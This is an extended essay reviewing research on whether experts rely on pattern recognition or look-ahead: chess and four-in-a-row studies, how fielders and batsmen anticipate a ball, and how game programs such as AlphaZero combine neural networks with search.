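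Among beginners too, better memory for positions goes with greater skill. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports that the ability to rebuild real positions from memory explained 35% of the differences in rating among novice university students, while planning time did not predict their strength. This does not establish the headline's claim that pattern recognition drives skill. Stronger students may remember positions better because they understand them, and rebuilding a position is a different task from choosing a move in it.

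### Julio Kaplan adds numbers

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tried a more direct test in the 1980s. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master, and the Dreyfus brothers concluded that he could play well with his analytical mind fully occupied.

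A single case with no comparison can't establish this. We would need to know how Kaplan did against the same opponent when he wasn't adding. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player who is 100 points stronger than her opponent can expect to score 64%. If Kaplan was 100 points stronger and the adding lowered his strength by 50 points, he would still expect to score about 57% and win the series, despite playing noticeably worse than usual. At five seconds a move, his opponent also had little time to calculate.

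Trevor Robbins and colleagues ran a more careful version in 1996, giving players of many strengths tactical positions to solve while they did a second task. Their solutions were no worse when the second task occupied only their inner speech. They got worse when it used spatial memory, and especially when it demanded general concentration, as producing random letters does. The decline was as large for strong players as for weak ones. It should have been smaller for strong players if they relied on intuition while weaker players relied on calculation.

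### Taking away the time

Most researchers have tried to separate recognition from look-ahead by varying how much time players have to choose a move. Recognition is faster, so time pressure should hurt players who depend on look-ahead more than those who depend on recognition.

In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared results from three samples of blitz tournaments with the players' ordinary ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time.

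This is impressive, but it means only that blitz ranks players in nearly the same order as slow chess. Imagine three players rated 2,400, 2,200 and 2,000 who each play 300 points worse at blitz. Their blitz and slow results would correlate perfectly, even though all three chose much worse moves at blitz. Burns also predicted that blitz would narrow the gaps between players because it restricts search, but less so among stronger players. The data supported both predictions, and he wrote that search was undoubtedly important.

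Blitz players can also calculate more than one might expect given the short time limit. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* cites a finding from Chang and Lane's *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) that players make most moves very quickly and spend considerable time on the key ones.

The same doubt applies to simultaneous play. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that Garry Kasparov performed only slightly below his tournament level when he played several strong opponents at once. When Gobet later added four more matches, Kasparov's median performance rating was 2,682, but the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. Although Kasparov had little time per move, he could choose which board to spend it on.

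Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared rapid games between top grandmasters, taken from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, with slow games between the same players. The players had less than 30 seconds a move on average in the rapid games and about three minutes in the slow ones. The researchers used a chess program to count blunders, which they defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best move. According to Gobet, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. In rapid games played blindfold, without sight of the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rate in ordinary rapid games.

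With less than a sixth of the time, the players made 36.5% more blunders. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if search were the key to the players' skill, their play should have suffered much more.

Gobet's argument assumes that less search means proportionally worse play, but a search tree grows exponentially with depth. A player who considers three moves at each step has to examine three times as many positions to see one step further. With a sixth of the time, she loses fewer than two steps of depth (log 6 / log 3 is about 1.6). A modest rise in blunders is roughly what one might expect from a player who still looks ahead, but slightly less far. Gobet makes a stronger point when he says that a program which flags only large mistakes misses the accumulation of small ones,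 which probably decides more games at this level.

Grandmasters choose worse moves when they have less time to think, but not dramatically worse. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) used tactical problems to examine the gain from thinking longer. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) reports that they gave expert players complex positions and varied how long the players could think, and takes the results to mean that experts are better off thinking. Theirs is one of several studies in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves with more time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an expert's first impression already contains the answer.

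The quality of a player's first impression may depend on the position. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) compared tactical positions, which turn on the next few moves, with strategic ones, which turn on long-term advantages. Players gave a quick choice, then other candidates, then a final choice. The less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. When Raab and colleagues repeated the design with slightly weaker players, the first move they thought of had no clear advantage over the later ones. Calculation seems to help most in tactical positions, where players don't need a long plan. Long-term decisions, such as where to put the rooks, may depend more on recognition.

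### A familiar solution that hides a better one

Recognition can also prevent players from finding a good move. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet published experiments with a position that contained two forced wins, a checkmate in five moves that strong players know well and a less familiar win in three. The researchers asked for the shortest win, and many strong players found the familiar one and missed the other. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter win. Across the experiments, the familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, though the strongest players were the least affected.

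The players said they kept looking for something better after finding the first mate. Bilalić and his colleagues tracked their eyes and found that the players kept looking at the squares that mattered for the mate they already had. So the players did search, but what they had recognised determined where they looked. Dreyfus's account of expertise does not lead one to expect this failure, since the players went wrong in exactly the kind of position they knew best. The result also makes it hard to credit a move to recognition or look-ahead alone, because here recognition shaped the look-ahead.

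The players recognised a whole five-move sequence ending in checkmate that they had learned years earlier, and they already had the last move in mind when they played the first.

### Measuring depth in four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves, which makes it hard to infer how far ahead they looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough study of the question, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game still has about 12 million billion positions in which play can continue.

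The researchers wrote a computer model of a player and adjusted it until it played like a particular person. The model first gives each position a quick score. It counts useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds something for pieces near the centre. It then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. This scoring corresponds roughly to recognition.

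The model then looks ahead. Suppose Black has two promising moves, which lead to positions with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model takes the first and considers three replies by White, which lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, so Black's first move is worth only 0.3, and the model switches to the second. It keeps extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and drops moves that score far below the best alternative. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. If that probability is one in a hundred, it will search for a hundred rounds on average.

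To play like a person, the model also has to make mistakes. It adds random noise to its scores, occasionally makes a random move, and ignores some of the patterns on the board before each turn. Ignoring patterns represents lapses of attention, and without it the model could not explain why people fail to block an obvious threat. Strong players have such lapses too. An article in The Psychologist on chess errors describes how Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz.

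Because nobody can observe a person's search directly, the researchers looked for the values of the model's ten parameters that made the person's moves most probable. Someone who regularly avoids traps that close four moves later gets values that produce long searches. The researchers then ran the fitted model in 5,482 positions and measured the length of the line of best play it found in each. The average length is the person's *planning depth*. It counts both sides' moves, so a depth of five means three of the player's own moves and two replies.

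In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves that researchers had not used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. Its predictions of how long people took over each move had an average correlation of 0.35 with the actual times. The researchers also tracked the eyes of ten players and found a correlation of 0.54 between the squares the players looked at and those the model visited in its search. A version of the model without look-ahead predicted people's choices less well. This is good evidence that players look ahead, because the quick scores alone should have been enough if people relied only on recognition.

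Thirty people then played against the computer for about three and a half hours over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the whole experiment. They also overlooked fewer patterns, and they played slightly faster, so longer thinking time does not explain the deeper planning. Their strength increased by about 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights people gave to the different patterns did not improve.

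The team also studied 1,000 users of a phone app, each of whom had played at least 100 games. The users' planning depth again rose by almost one move over those games. Their judgement of the patterns also improved, perhaps because it started out worse than that of the people in the laboratory.

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They looked further ahead when they had more time, but did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit. This after-the-fact explanation may be right, but it is not obvious why people with more time should notice less.

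The estimated depth, usually between four and six, needs some caution because it is higher than the players' own reports and earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues say that the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely, because the noise in its scores adds up along each line. The model also often continues to search after its decision has stopped changing, which people seem to avoid. When the researchers let it stop earlier, the estimated depths fell but the more skilled players still looked further ahead, so the increase in depth with skill is better established than the exact depth.

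These "experts" had only a few hours of practice at a game that Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, call relatively simple. Chess has many patterns that players discover only through long experience or teaching, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect pattern knowledge to matter more there. People who have never played a game may search very little, as *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues. That paper represents the experienced player with a model closely based on van Opheusden's, with a depth of about five.

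A memory test suggests how practice lets people search deeper. The researchers showed 96 positions for ten seconds each to 19 people who had taken part in the five sessions and 19 who had never played. In one position with three pieces in a row, 84.2% of the experienced players rebuilt the row correctly, compared with 42.1% of the others. The researchers propose that people who see the important patterns more clearly can judge more positions per second, and so look further in the same time. If so, experts look further ahead partly because they recognize patterns better.

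### When players stop to think

Online chess sites record how long players take over every move, so researchers can study thinking time in games that people play for their own reasons. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.5 million Lichess games to find out whether players think longest when thinking is most useful.

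For each position, researchers used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looks best at first sight and the move that looks best after a search fifteen steps deep. The benefit of thinking is how much the second move improves the chance of winning compared with the first. In one position, Black can take a pawn with the queen, but deeper search shows that White can then sacrifice a rook and reach checkmate. In another, the obvious capture is also the best move, so the benefit is zero.

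Players took longer when the benefit was greater. In ten-minute games, they spent 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was 0.67 seconds. The relationship was slightly stronger in better players. Players also took longer over some positions where the obvious move was correct but hard to be sure of without checking.

Russek and colleagues do not claim that anyone consciously weighs these benefits. A player senses that a position is dangerous before she has found the danger, and she must do so quickly, since calculating whether to calculate would use up the time she is trying to save. A trained feel for critical positions is a plausible explanation. If that is right, part of what Bourdieu called the feel for the game is knowing when to calculate instead of relying on that feel.

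A player who takes longer to move may be comparing two safe moves or may have stepped away, rather than looking further ahead. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, therefore checked whether the extra time led to better moves. They chose two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times. Players in slower games chose better moves, up to a point, in the position where thinking had a benefit of about 0.15, but not in the position where it had no benefit.

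The weaker players gained most from slower games. The stronger players also improved, but their moves were already quite good at the fastest speed. This is close to what Dreyfus would expect, at least in this one position, but it could also mean that strong players can do the necessary calculation in a few seconds. Players also choose their own speed, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways from those who prefer fast ones.

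*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) examined time pressure using programs trained to imitate human moves. A program without access to the clock chose better moves than people who were desperately short of time, by an average of 14.9 hundredths of a pawn per move. A program that could use the clock came within 1.4 hundredths of the human level. Both programs faced the same 329,000 positions, so difficult positions alone can't explain why people in time trouble play worse. But the loss may not all come from shallower search, because haste can also make people skip a final check or drop a piece on the wrong square.

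### From looking ahead to having a plan

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes calculation from strategic planning. Calculation means exploring particular continuations and their consequences, while strategic planning means setting or comparing longer-term goals that organise many moves. The experiments with clocks and search trees are mostly about calculation, even when the researchers call it planning.

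The four-in-a-row model calculates afresh on every turn, so it looks ahead without holding a plan, as a Nim player might. Yet when thirty people who knew the game watched clips averaging about nine moves, they correctly identified whether the model or a human was playing only 55.4% of the time. They did substantially better than chance only on clips of more than ten moves. If people committed to plans for a whole game, one might expect the difference to be easier to see, although four-in-a-row may be too short for such plans to be worth making.

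A player can also carry out a plan without looking ahead at the time. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, counts chess openings as plans with a branch for each likely reply. A grandmaster typically keeps about a dozen ready. She may play her first ten moves in ten seconds because she spent a week last month choosing this opening for this opponent.

Epstein reports in *Building a Worthy Opponent* that Go masters look only about four moves ahead on average, counting both sides, and consider no more than three possibilities at each step. They also readily associate plans with the patterns they see. A master who recognises a weak group of stones later in a game may therefore think at once of a way to attack it, including moves well beyond the four she has calculated. We can't tell from her speed or search depth whether she has adopted that plan or only thought of it.

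One way to test whether a chess player is following a plan would be to see whether she sticks to it when another option is just as good. Suppose a grandmaster has spent three moves bringing a knight towards the enemy king, and a second grandmaster takes over without having seen those moves. The position offers two equally good continuations, one with the knight and one on the other side of the board. If players in the first grandmaster's place usually carry on with the knight, while their replacements choose either continuation about equally often, something other than the position must explain the difference. It could be a plan or a habit of finishing what one has started.

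## How ball players anticipate

When a batter hits a high ball, a good fielder is usually running the right way within a second, and she reaches the ball just as it comes down. Bourdieu thought such a player perceives what is about to happen as part of the present, which he called "protention", but he never explained how this gets her to the right place. She might work out where the ball will land and run there, in which case something in her represents a future state. Or she might respond from moment to moment to what she sees, and not know where she is going until she arrives. Researchers can test these possibilities more directly than they can in chess, because they can measure both what a fielder sees and how she moves.

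### Running without a destination

Suppose the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height, flies towards her at a constant horizontal speed *v*, and returns to eye height after *T* seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height above her eyes after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If she is standing where the ball will land, its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of its elevation angle, the angle at which she has to look up, is the height divided by the distance:

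tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*v*

Since *g* and *v* don't change, the tangent rises at a constant rate. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed this out in 1968.

If she is standing in the wrong place, the rate changes. Suppose the ball travels at 15 metres per second and lands 45 metres away after three seconds, and take *g* as 10. The tangent then rises as follows for three fielders who stand still:

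| Time | 5 m too far back | At the landing place | 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 seconds | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A fielder who sees the ball's rise slow down is too far back and should run forward, while one who sees it speed up is too far forward and should run back.

Suppose the fielder who is too far back starts to run, adjusting her speed so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation keeps rising steadily. Her horizontal distance from the ball is always its height above her eyes divided by this tangent. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero and the tangent is still positive, so her distance from the ball must also be zero.

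For example, if she waits one second, the tangent has reached 0.29 and is rising by about 0.27 per second. To keep it rising at that rate, she has to cover just under two metres in the next second and just over three in the last, and she is still running at more than three metres per second when the ball arrives. She only has to run faster when the rise slows down and slower when it speeds up, and doesn't need to know when the ball will land or that it will land 45 metres from the bat.

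Psychologists call this strategy *optical acceleration cancellation*, but "the tangent rule" is shorter. Its target is a steady rise in the tangent, which concerns only how the ball looks now. A fielder who has learned to run this way has a very pure anticipatory disposition. Dreyfus's comparison with the game of "hot" and "cold" lacked a source for the clues. Under the tangent rule, the fielder gets her clues from the changing tangent, and nobody needs to know where the ball will land.

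### Fielders on film

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers while a bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each. The balls came straight towards the catcher and fell up to about 10 metres in front or behind. Of the 42 successful catches they analysed, only three showed a reliable departure from a steadily rising tangent. The result held despite air resistance, which shortened one kind of flight from about 46 metres to 36. The argument from height and distance doesn't depend on the exact shape of the ball's path.

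The catchers were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. In a second experiment, one catcher faced higher balls that took about four seconds instead of three to reach much the same place. He ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball. If he had known where it would land, he could have run there and waited, which would have been safer. McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that he may have known but not used the knowledge, but the tangent rule explains his behaviour without assuming that he knew.

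Players can't tell us which method they use. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know which way to run. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the changing angle of gaze. Many of the others said they would judge by the highest point of the ball's flight, but fielders start running before the ball gets there. In a later experiment, some people who had just caught a ball were aware of having an aim but confidently chose a description of their gaze that would have guaranteed a miss.

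The main rival to the tangent rule also doesn't require fielders to predict where the ball will land. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, objected that people are poor at detecting acceleration but good at noticing curves. They proposed that a fielder runs so that the ball appears to climb in a straight line against the background. This works only for balls hit to one side, which fielders do find easier than balls hit straight at them.

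They filmed two students from a tower and found that 71% of the students' 28 running paths curved as the theory predicts. Only 3% had the constant speed that Chapman's version of the tangent rule requires. When two students ran with a camera on one shoulder, a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation in the ball's apparent path in a typical catch. But a steady rise accounted for over 99% of the variation in the tangent, so the same catches fit the tangent rule at least as well. McLeod and Dienes had also dropped the constant-speed requirement, since a fielder can keep the tangent rising at a steady rate while her own speed varies.

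Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, tested the theories against each other by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, which nobody can do on a real field. According to Brown University (2010), the participants were twelve of its varsity baseball and softball players. They ran as the tangent rule predicts, not as they would have if they were straightening the ball's apparent path or running to a place calculated from its early flight. This is good evidence against the theory that fielders make one prediction and stick to it, but weaker evidence against the theory that they keep correcting their prediction.

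Fielders' mistakes can also show which rule they follow, just as changing the rules of Nim can show that a player has only been drilled. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) examines high balls that spin so strongly that they loop or change direction near the top of their flight. A fielder using the tangent rule would run one way and then the other, as professionals sometimes do when chasing these balls. The explanation is persuasive, but it is based on calculated flights, not measurements of fielders' eyes.

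### Fielders who may predict after all

The American outfielder Willie Mays was famous for catches that seem to contradict the rule. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports a claim by Chodosh and colleagues that players like Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. However, *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* says the evidence that successful catchers look away from the ball is anecdotal. Waiting doesn't prove that a player predicted the landing point either, because in McLeod, Reed and Dienes's extension of the tangent rule to balls hit to one side, a fielder who is already at the right depth may move sideways and then wait.

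More seriously, a fielder who predicts can look exactly like one who follows a rule. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues simulated a catcher that estimates where the ball is and works out the best sequence of movements for the rest of the flight. It makes the first movement, then starts again with what it now sees. When the ball stayed in view, the catcher's running satisfied the tangent rule, the straight-path rule and two others. Yet *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) points out that the catcher neither measures nor represents any of the angles in those rules. A steadily rising tangent therefore doesn't prove that a fielder is using it to steer.

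Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, looked for a case where the two theories differ and found one in gravity. The tangent rule doesn't use gravity, but a prediction requires an assumed value for it. Their model estimates the ball's distance from how large it looks. For a ball that will land where the viewer stands, the remaining time is then twice the tangent's rate of rise, multiplied by the distance and divided by *g*. In the earlier example, after one second the ball is 30 metres away and the tangent is rising by a third per second, so the remaining time is 2 × ⅓ × 30 / 10, or two seconds. A fielder could therefore base a prediction on the same visual quantity that the rule keeps steady. If gravity were 10% stronger and she assumed the usual value, she would get 2.2 seconds instead.

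The researchers analysed data from 11 people who walked after virtual balls that landed three metres away, under normal gravity or gravity that was 10% weaker or stronger. In stronger gravity, people strayed further from the ball's line of flight. A simulated fielder that kept updating its prediction reproduced this, provided it gave about 19% weight to Earth's gravity and the rest to the gravity acting on the ball. A simulated fielder using a version of the tangent rule did not, even with extra adjustable settings. Both simulations matched the walkers' speeds closely, explaining 98% and 94% of the variation in sideways speed.

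This experiment is the best evidence so far that people predict while they run, but the task may have encouraged them to. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to head for where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it had arrived. They were not selected for skill and got no feedback on how well they had done. An experienced outfielder who can see the ball all the way has less need to predict.

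A rule that depends on seeing the ball can't guide a player when the ball disappears for longer. Bosco and colleagues (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, had people use a mouse to move a fielder on a screen under balls that were either visible throughout or hidden for about the last second. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* concludes that participants relied mostly on prediction for the hidden balls. Those who had not yet seen balls move unnaturally made the errors expected if they assumed normal gravity.

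The tangent rule also doesn't determine when a fielder should give up. One of McLeod and Dienes's catchers started too late and kept accelerating until the ball had gone over his head. McBeath and colleagues think a similar limitation explains why fielders run into walls, since they can tell that they are on course for the ball but not where they will reach it. A fielder who sees at once that a ball is out of reach and turns to take the rebound must be using something other than the rule. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that the rule does not account for people's judgements of whether they can catch a ball.

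### Before the ball is hit

A batsman facing a fast bowler has about half a second to respond, far less than the several seconds a fielder has to correct her course. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (2026) argues that players cannot rely on feedback alone, because signals take time to travel through the nervous system. If a player takes 200 milliseconds to respond to what she sees, a ball travelling at 25 metres per second moves five metres in that time. But players don't have to predict everything, even when the ball is fast. *The earlier you know, the smoother you act* (2026), a study of jugglers, cites research in which table-tennis players adjusted even fast shots to the changing image of the ball.

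In 2000 Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded the eye movements of three cricket batsmen, from a professional to a weak amateur, as they faced a bowling machine. Each batsman watched the ball leave the machine, then moved his eyes to where it would bounce and waited for it there. After the bounce, he followed it for another 100 to 200 milliseconds. The better players moved their eyes to the bounce point sooner. The batsmen weren't just following what they saw, because their eyes reached that point before the ball did and nothing on the ground marked it.

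The jump could still be a drilled response, in which a certain kind of release sends the eyes to a certain spot, and data from three batsmen can't settle whether it is. But according to Aguado and López-Moliner, other experiments have found that people adjust these anticipatory eye movements when conditions change, which is easier to explain if they use an estimate of the ball's path. *Gaze-in-wild* (2019) recorded something similar in ordinary catching, where people's heads tracked a thrown ball while their eyes jumped ahead of it, finally to the hand that would catch it.

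Experts can predict the flight of a ball or shuttle before it begins. In 1987, Bruce Abernethy and David Russell showed badminton players film of an opponent's strokes, stopped it at various moments, and asked where the shuttle would land. Experts gained useful information from the period between about 170 and 80 milliseconds before the racket hit the shuttle, while novices did not. When the researchers masked parts of the picture, they found that experts were using the opponent's arm as well as the racket. In 2006, Sean Müller, Abernethy and Damian Farrow found that highly skilled cricket batsmen could use the bowler's hand and arm to judge a delivery before he released it, while less skilled batsmen could not.

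These experiments show that experts *can* predict from early cues. People may use information differently when they watch a film and give an answer than when they have to hit a ball. Experts in a real match also know the score and the opponent's habits. *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks* (2026) treats prediction and continuous adjustment as parts of one process. A batsman can watch the bowler's arm to decide whether to step forward, then watch the bounce to time the stroke.

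Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues tested in 2008 whether this ability comes from watching a sport or from playing it. They stopped films of basketball free throws at different moments and asked viewers whether the ball would go in. Professional players judged this earlier and more accurately than novices, and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had seen many free throws. The players' advantage appeared before the ball left the thrower's hand. In a second experiment, the researchers stimulated the brain's motor area and measured how the viewers' hand muscles responded. Players and experienced watchers both responded more strongly to basketball shots than to other scenes, but only the players showed a response at a particular moment in throws that were going to miss.

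Players' own practice at throwing probably helps them read other people's throws. But the groups differed in more than practice, since people with a good eye for movement may be more likely to become professionals. A player who predicts a miss from the bend of a wrist may not be able to say what she saw.

### Attention to one's own movements

If players respond this well to things they cannot describe, thinking about their movements might get in the way. Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested this in 2002. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their swing and saying "stop" at the end of it. The researchers then had footballers dribble a ball around cones. Skilled players using their right foot were slower when tracking which side of the foot had last touched the ball than when listening for a particular word. Novices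 showed the opposite pattern, and so did the skilled players when using their less practised left foot.

Because the left-foot result compares a player with herself, it suggests that the effect depends on how well she has practised the movement, not on what sort of person becomes a good footballer. In 2004 Beilock and others found that experienced golfers also putted better when told to hurry than when told to take care, whereas novices did worse.

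These findings could explain *choking*, which is playing worse than usual because a lot depends on the result. Pressure may make people attend to movements they normally make automatically. In a 2001 study, Beilock and Carr found that people who had learned to putt in front of a camera, and so were used to feeling self-conscious, did not choke later when money was at stake. Experienced golfers in the same study could explain in detail how to putt, but remembered less than novices about the putt they had just taken. Minds Online connects this "expertise-induced amnesia" with remarks by famous athletes, including the American football player Walter Payton, who said of his moves, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it."

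Beilock's experiments support Dreyfus's view that attending to the details of a well-practised movement makes experts worse, but not his broader claim that monitoring of any kind does. Footballers don't normally track which side of their foot last touched the ball, so asking them to do it distracts them as well as directing their attention to the movement. Asking them to look for a teammate to pass to, or to notice when a defender is tiring, would be a fairer test of whether thinking harms play. Also, a golfer who forgets a putt may still have been aware of it at the time.

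Other researchers have found experts controlling their movements deliberately. Gunn Nyberg reported in 2015 that elite freestyle skiers keep track of how fast they are spinning in mid-air, so that they can tell whether they need to adjust before landing. They attend to their own bodies even though the movement is fast and highly practised. The study relies on observation and what the skiers said, and didn't test how they skied when prevented from attending, so it doesn't establish that attention made them ski better. But it fits Montero's view that experts often think while they perform. It also fits the proposal that they use thought for the parts of a task that vary, such as the speed of a spin, rather than for movements that are much the same every time, such as a short putt on a flat green.

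### Rules, predictions and plans

A *control rule* links what a player does now to what she perceives now. A *prediction* represents where or when something will happen, whether or not she is aware of the prediction. A *plan* also requires her to commit to a course of action. The journalists in Aglioti's study, for example, predicted the outcomes of free throws without committing to any action in response.

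McLeod and Dienes's films, McBeath and colleagues' films and the experiment by Fink and colleagues all favour a control rule for running to a high ball, though McBeath's films don't establish which rule. The evidence for prediction is strongest where the player has very little time or can't see the ball, as in Bosco's hidden flights, the badminton and cricket films, Aglioti's free throws and the batsmen's eye movements. Aguado and López-Moliner's evidence for prediction in running is less secure. Beilock's experiments are about attention and favour none of the three, because a golfer who putts better while listening for a tone may still have planned the putt a minute earlier by deciding to aim left of the hole.

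None of the experiments on catching and hitting shows that a player has a plan for the ball she is facing. Even the simulated catcher that computes its whole run commits only to its next movement, so it looks ahead without having a plan.

Players do plan between rallies. In a study reported in 2000, Sue McPherson asked college tennis players what they were thinking between points of real matches. The experts described detailed plans that took account of how the match was going, while novices rarely planned at all. A player's account is reasonable evidence here, because she is reporting what she has decided, not how her arm works. A plan to attack her opponent's backhand can determine where she aims for several games, but it doesn't specify where the next ball will bounce or how to reach it.

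## What happens inside game-playing programs

Researchers can read and change every number in a game-playing program. This lets them do something close to removing one of a tennis player's expectations in mid-rally and seeing whether she hits a different shot, which nobody can do with a real player. Programs are also useful to compare, because some calculate variations, some choose a move without calculating any, and some do both.

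### Search, policy, or both

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played mainly by search. As Epstein describes it, the program had an opening book that drew on more than 700,000 grandmaster games, and a database of endings with five or six pieces. In between, it usually looked six to eight moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a formula of 8,000 weighted terms. It then worked backwards from the scores to the present move, much as the calculator does in Nim. A program like this represents later positions explicitly, since it sets up each one in memory.

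Another program might have only a policy, a neural network that takes in the current position and produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The program plays the most probable move, much like the drilled Nim player. No step in the procedure explicitly examines a later position, although the network might still work one out internally.

Some programs that people call "searchless" do, strictly speaking, look one move ahead. They set up the position after each legal move, use a network to estimate who is winning there, and choose the move with the most favorable estimate.

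AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, both combine a neural network with search. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, now also adds a neural network to its classical search, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

### One AlphaZero move

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, for example 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when there are three legal moves. The value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

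The program now builds a tree of possible positions, one round at a time. Every round starts from the position on the board. At each position *s* along the way, the program follows the move *a* for which this sum is largest:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier rounds reached through the move, and *P* is the policy's probability for it. *N*(*s*) is the number of earlier rounds in which the search chose a move at this position, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number in which it chose this particular move. The number *c* sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, while the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

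With *c* equal to 1, the sums might look like this after 100 rounds:

| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

The next round therefore follows B, although A has the better average. It continues through the opponent's replies, which the program chooses by the same formula from the opponent's point of view, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates. If the value is 0.65 for the player to move at the start, B's average rises from 0.05 to 0.08, and the next round follows B again.

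After a fixed number of rounds or a time limit, the program plays the move with the most visits. It also trains on these visit counts, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains for Leela. Training adjusts the policy to match the counts and the value to match the result of the game. The policy learns to guess, in one pass, which moves a search would favour.

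In the first step, the policy need not represent anything later than the present position. The value forecasts the result, not any particular position on the way there. The search tree does contain later positions, and the visit counts that decide the move depend on them. AlphaZero therefore undoubtedly looks ahead, but this doesn't show whether its network does so when it runs without the search.

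### How strong the networks are without search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, quotes Andy Okun, then president of the American Go Association, who thought it won "by seeing patterns and shapes more deeply" and not by reading ahead better than people. DeepMind's 2017 ratings support the point about patterns, but they also show that reading ahead mattered a great deal. The network alone was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier program that had beaten the European champion. With search, which lets the program read ahead, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points weaker can expect to win about one game in 200,000.

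*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to play chess as well as possible without search. The researchers took 10 million human games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave them about 15 billion examples. They trained networks to predict these estimates, and their programs played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

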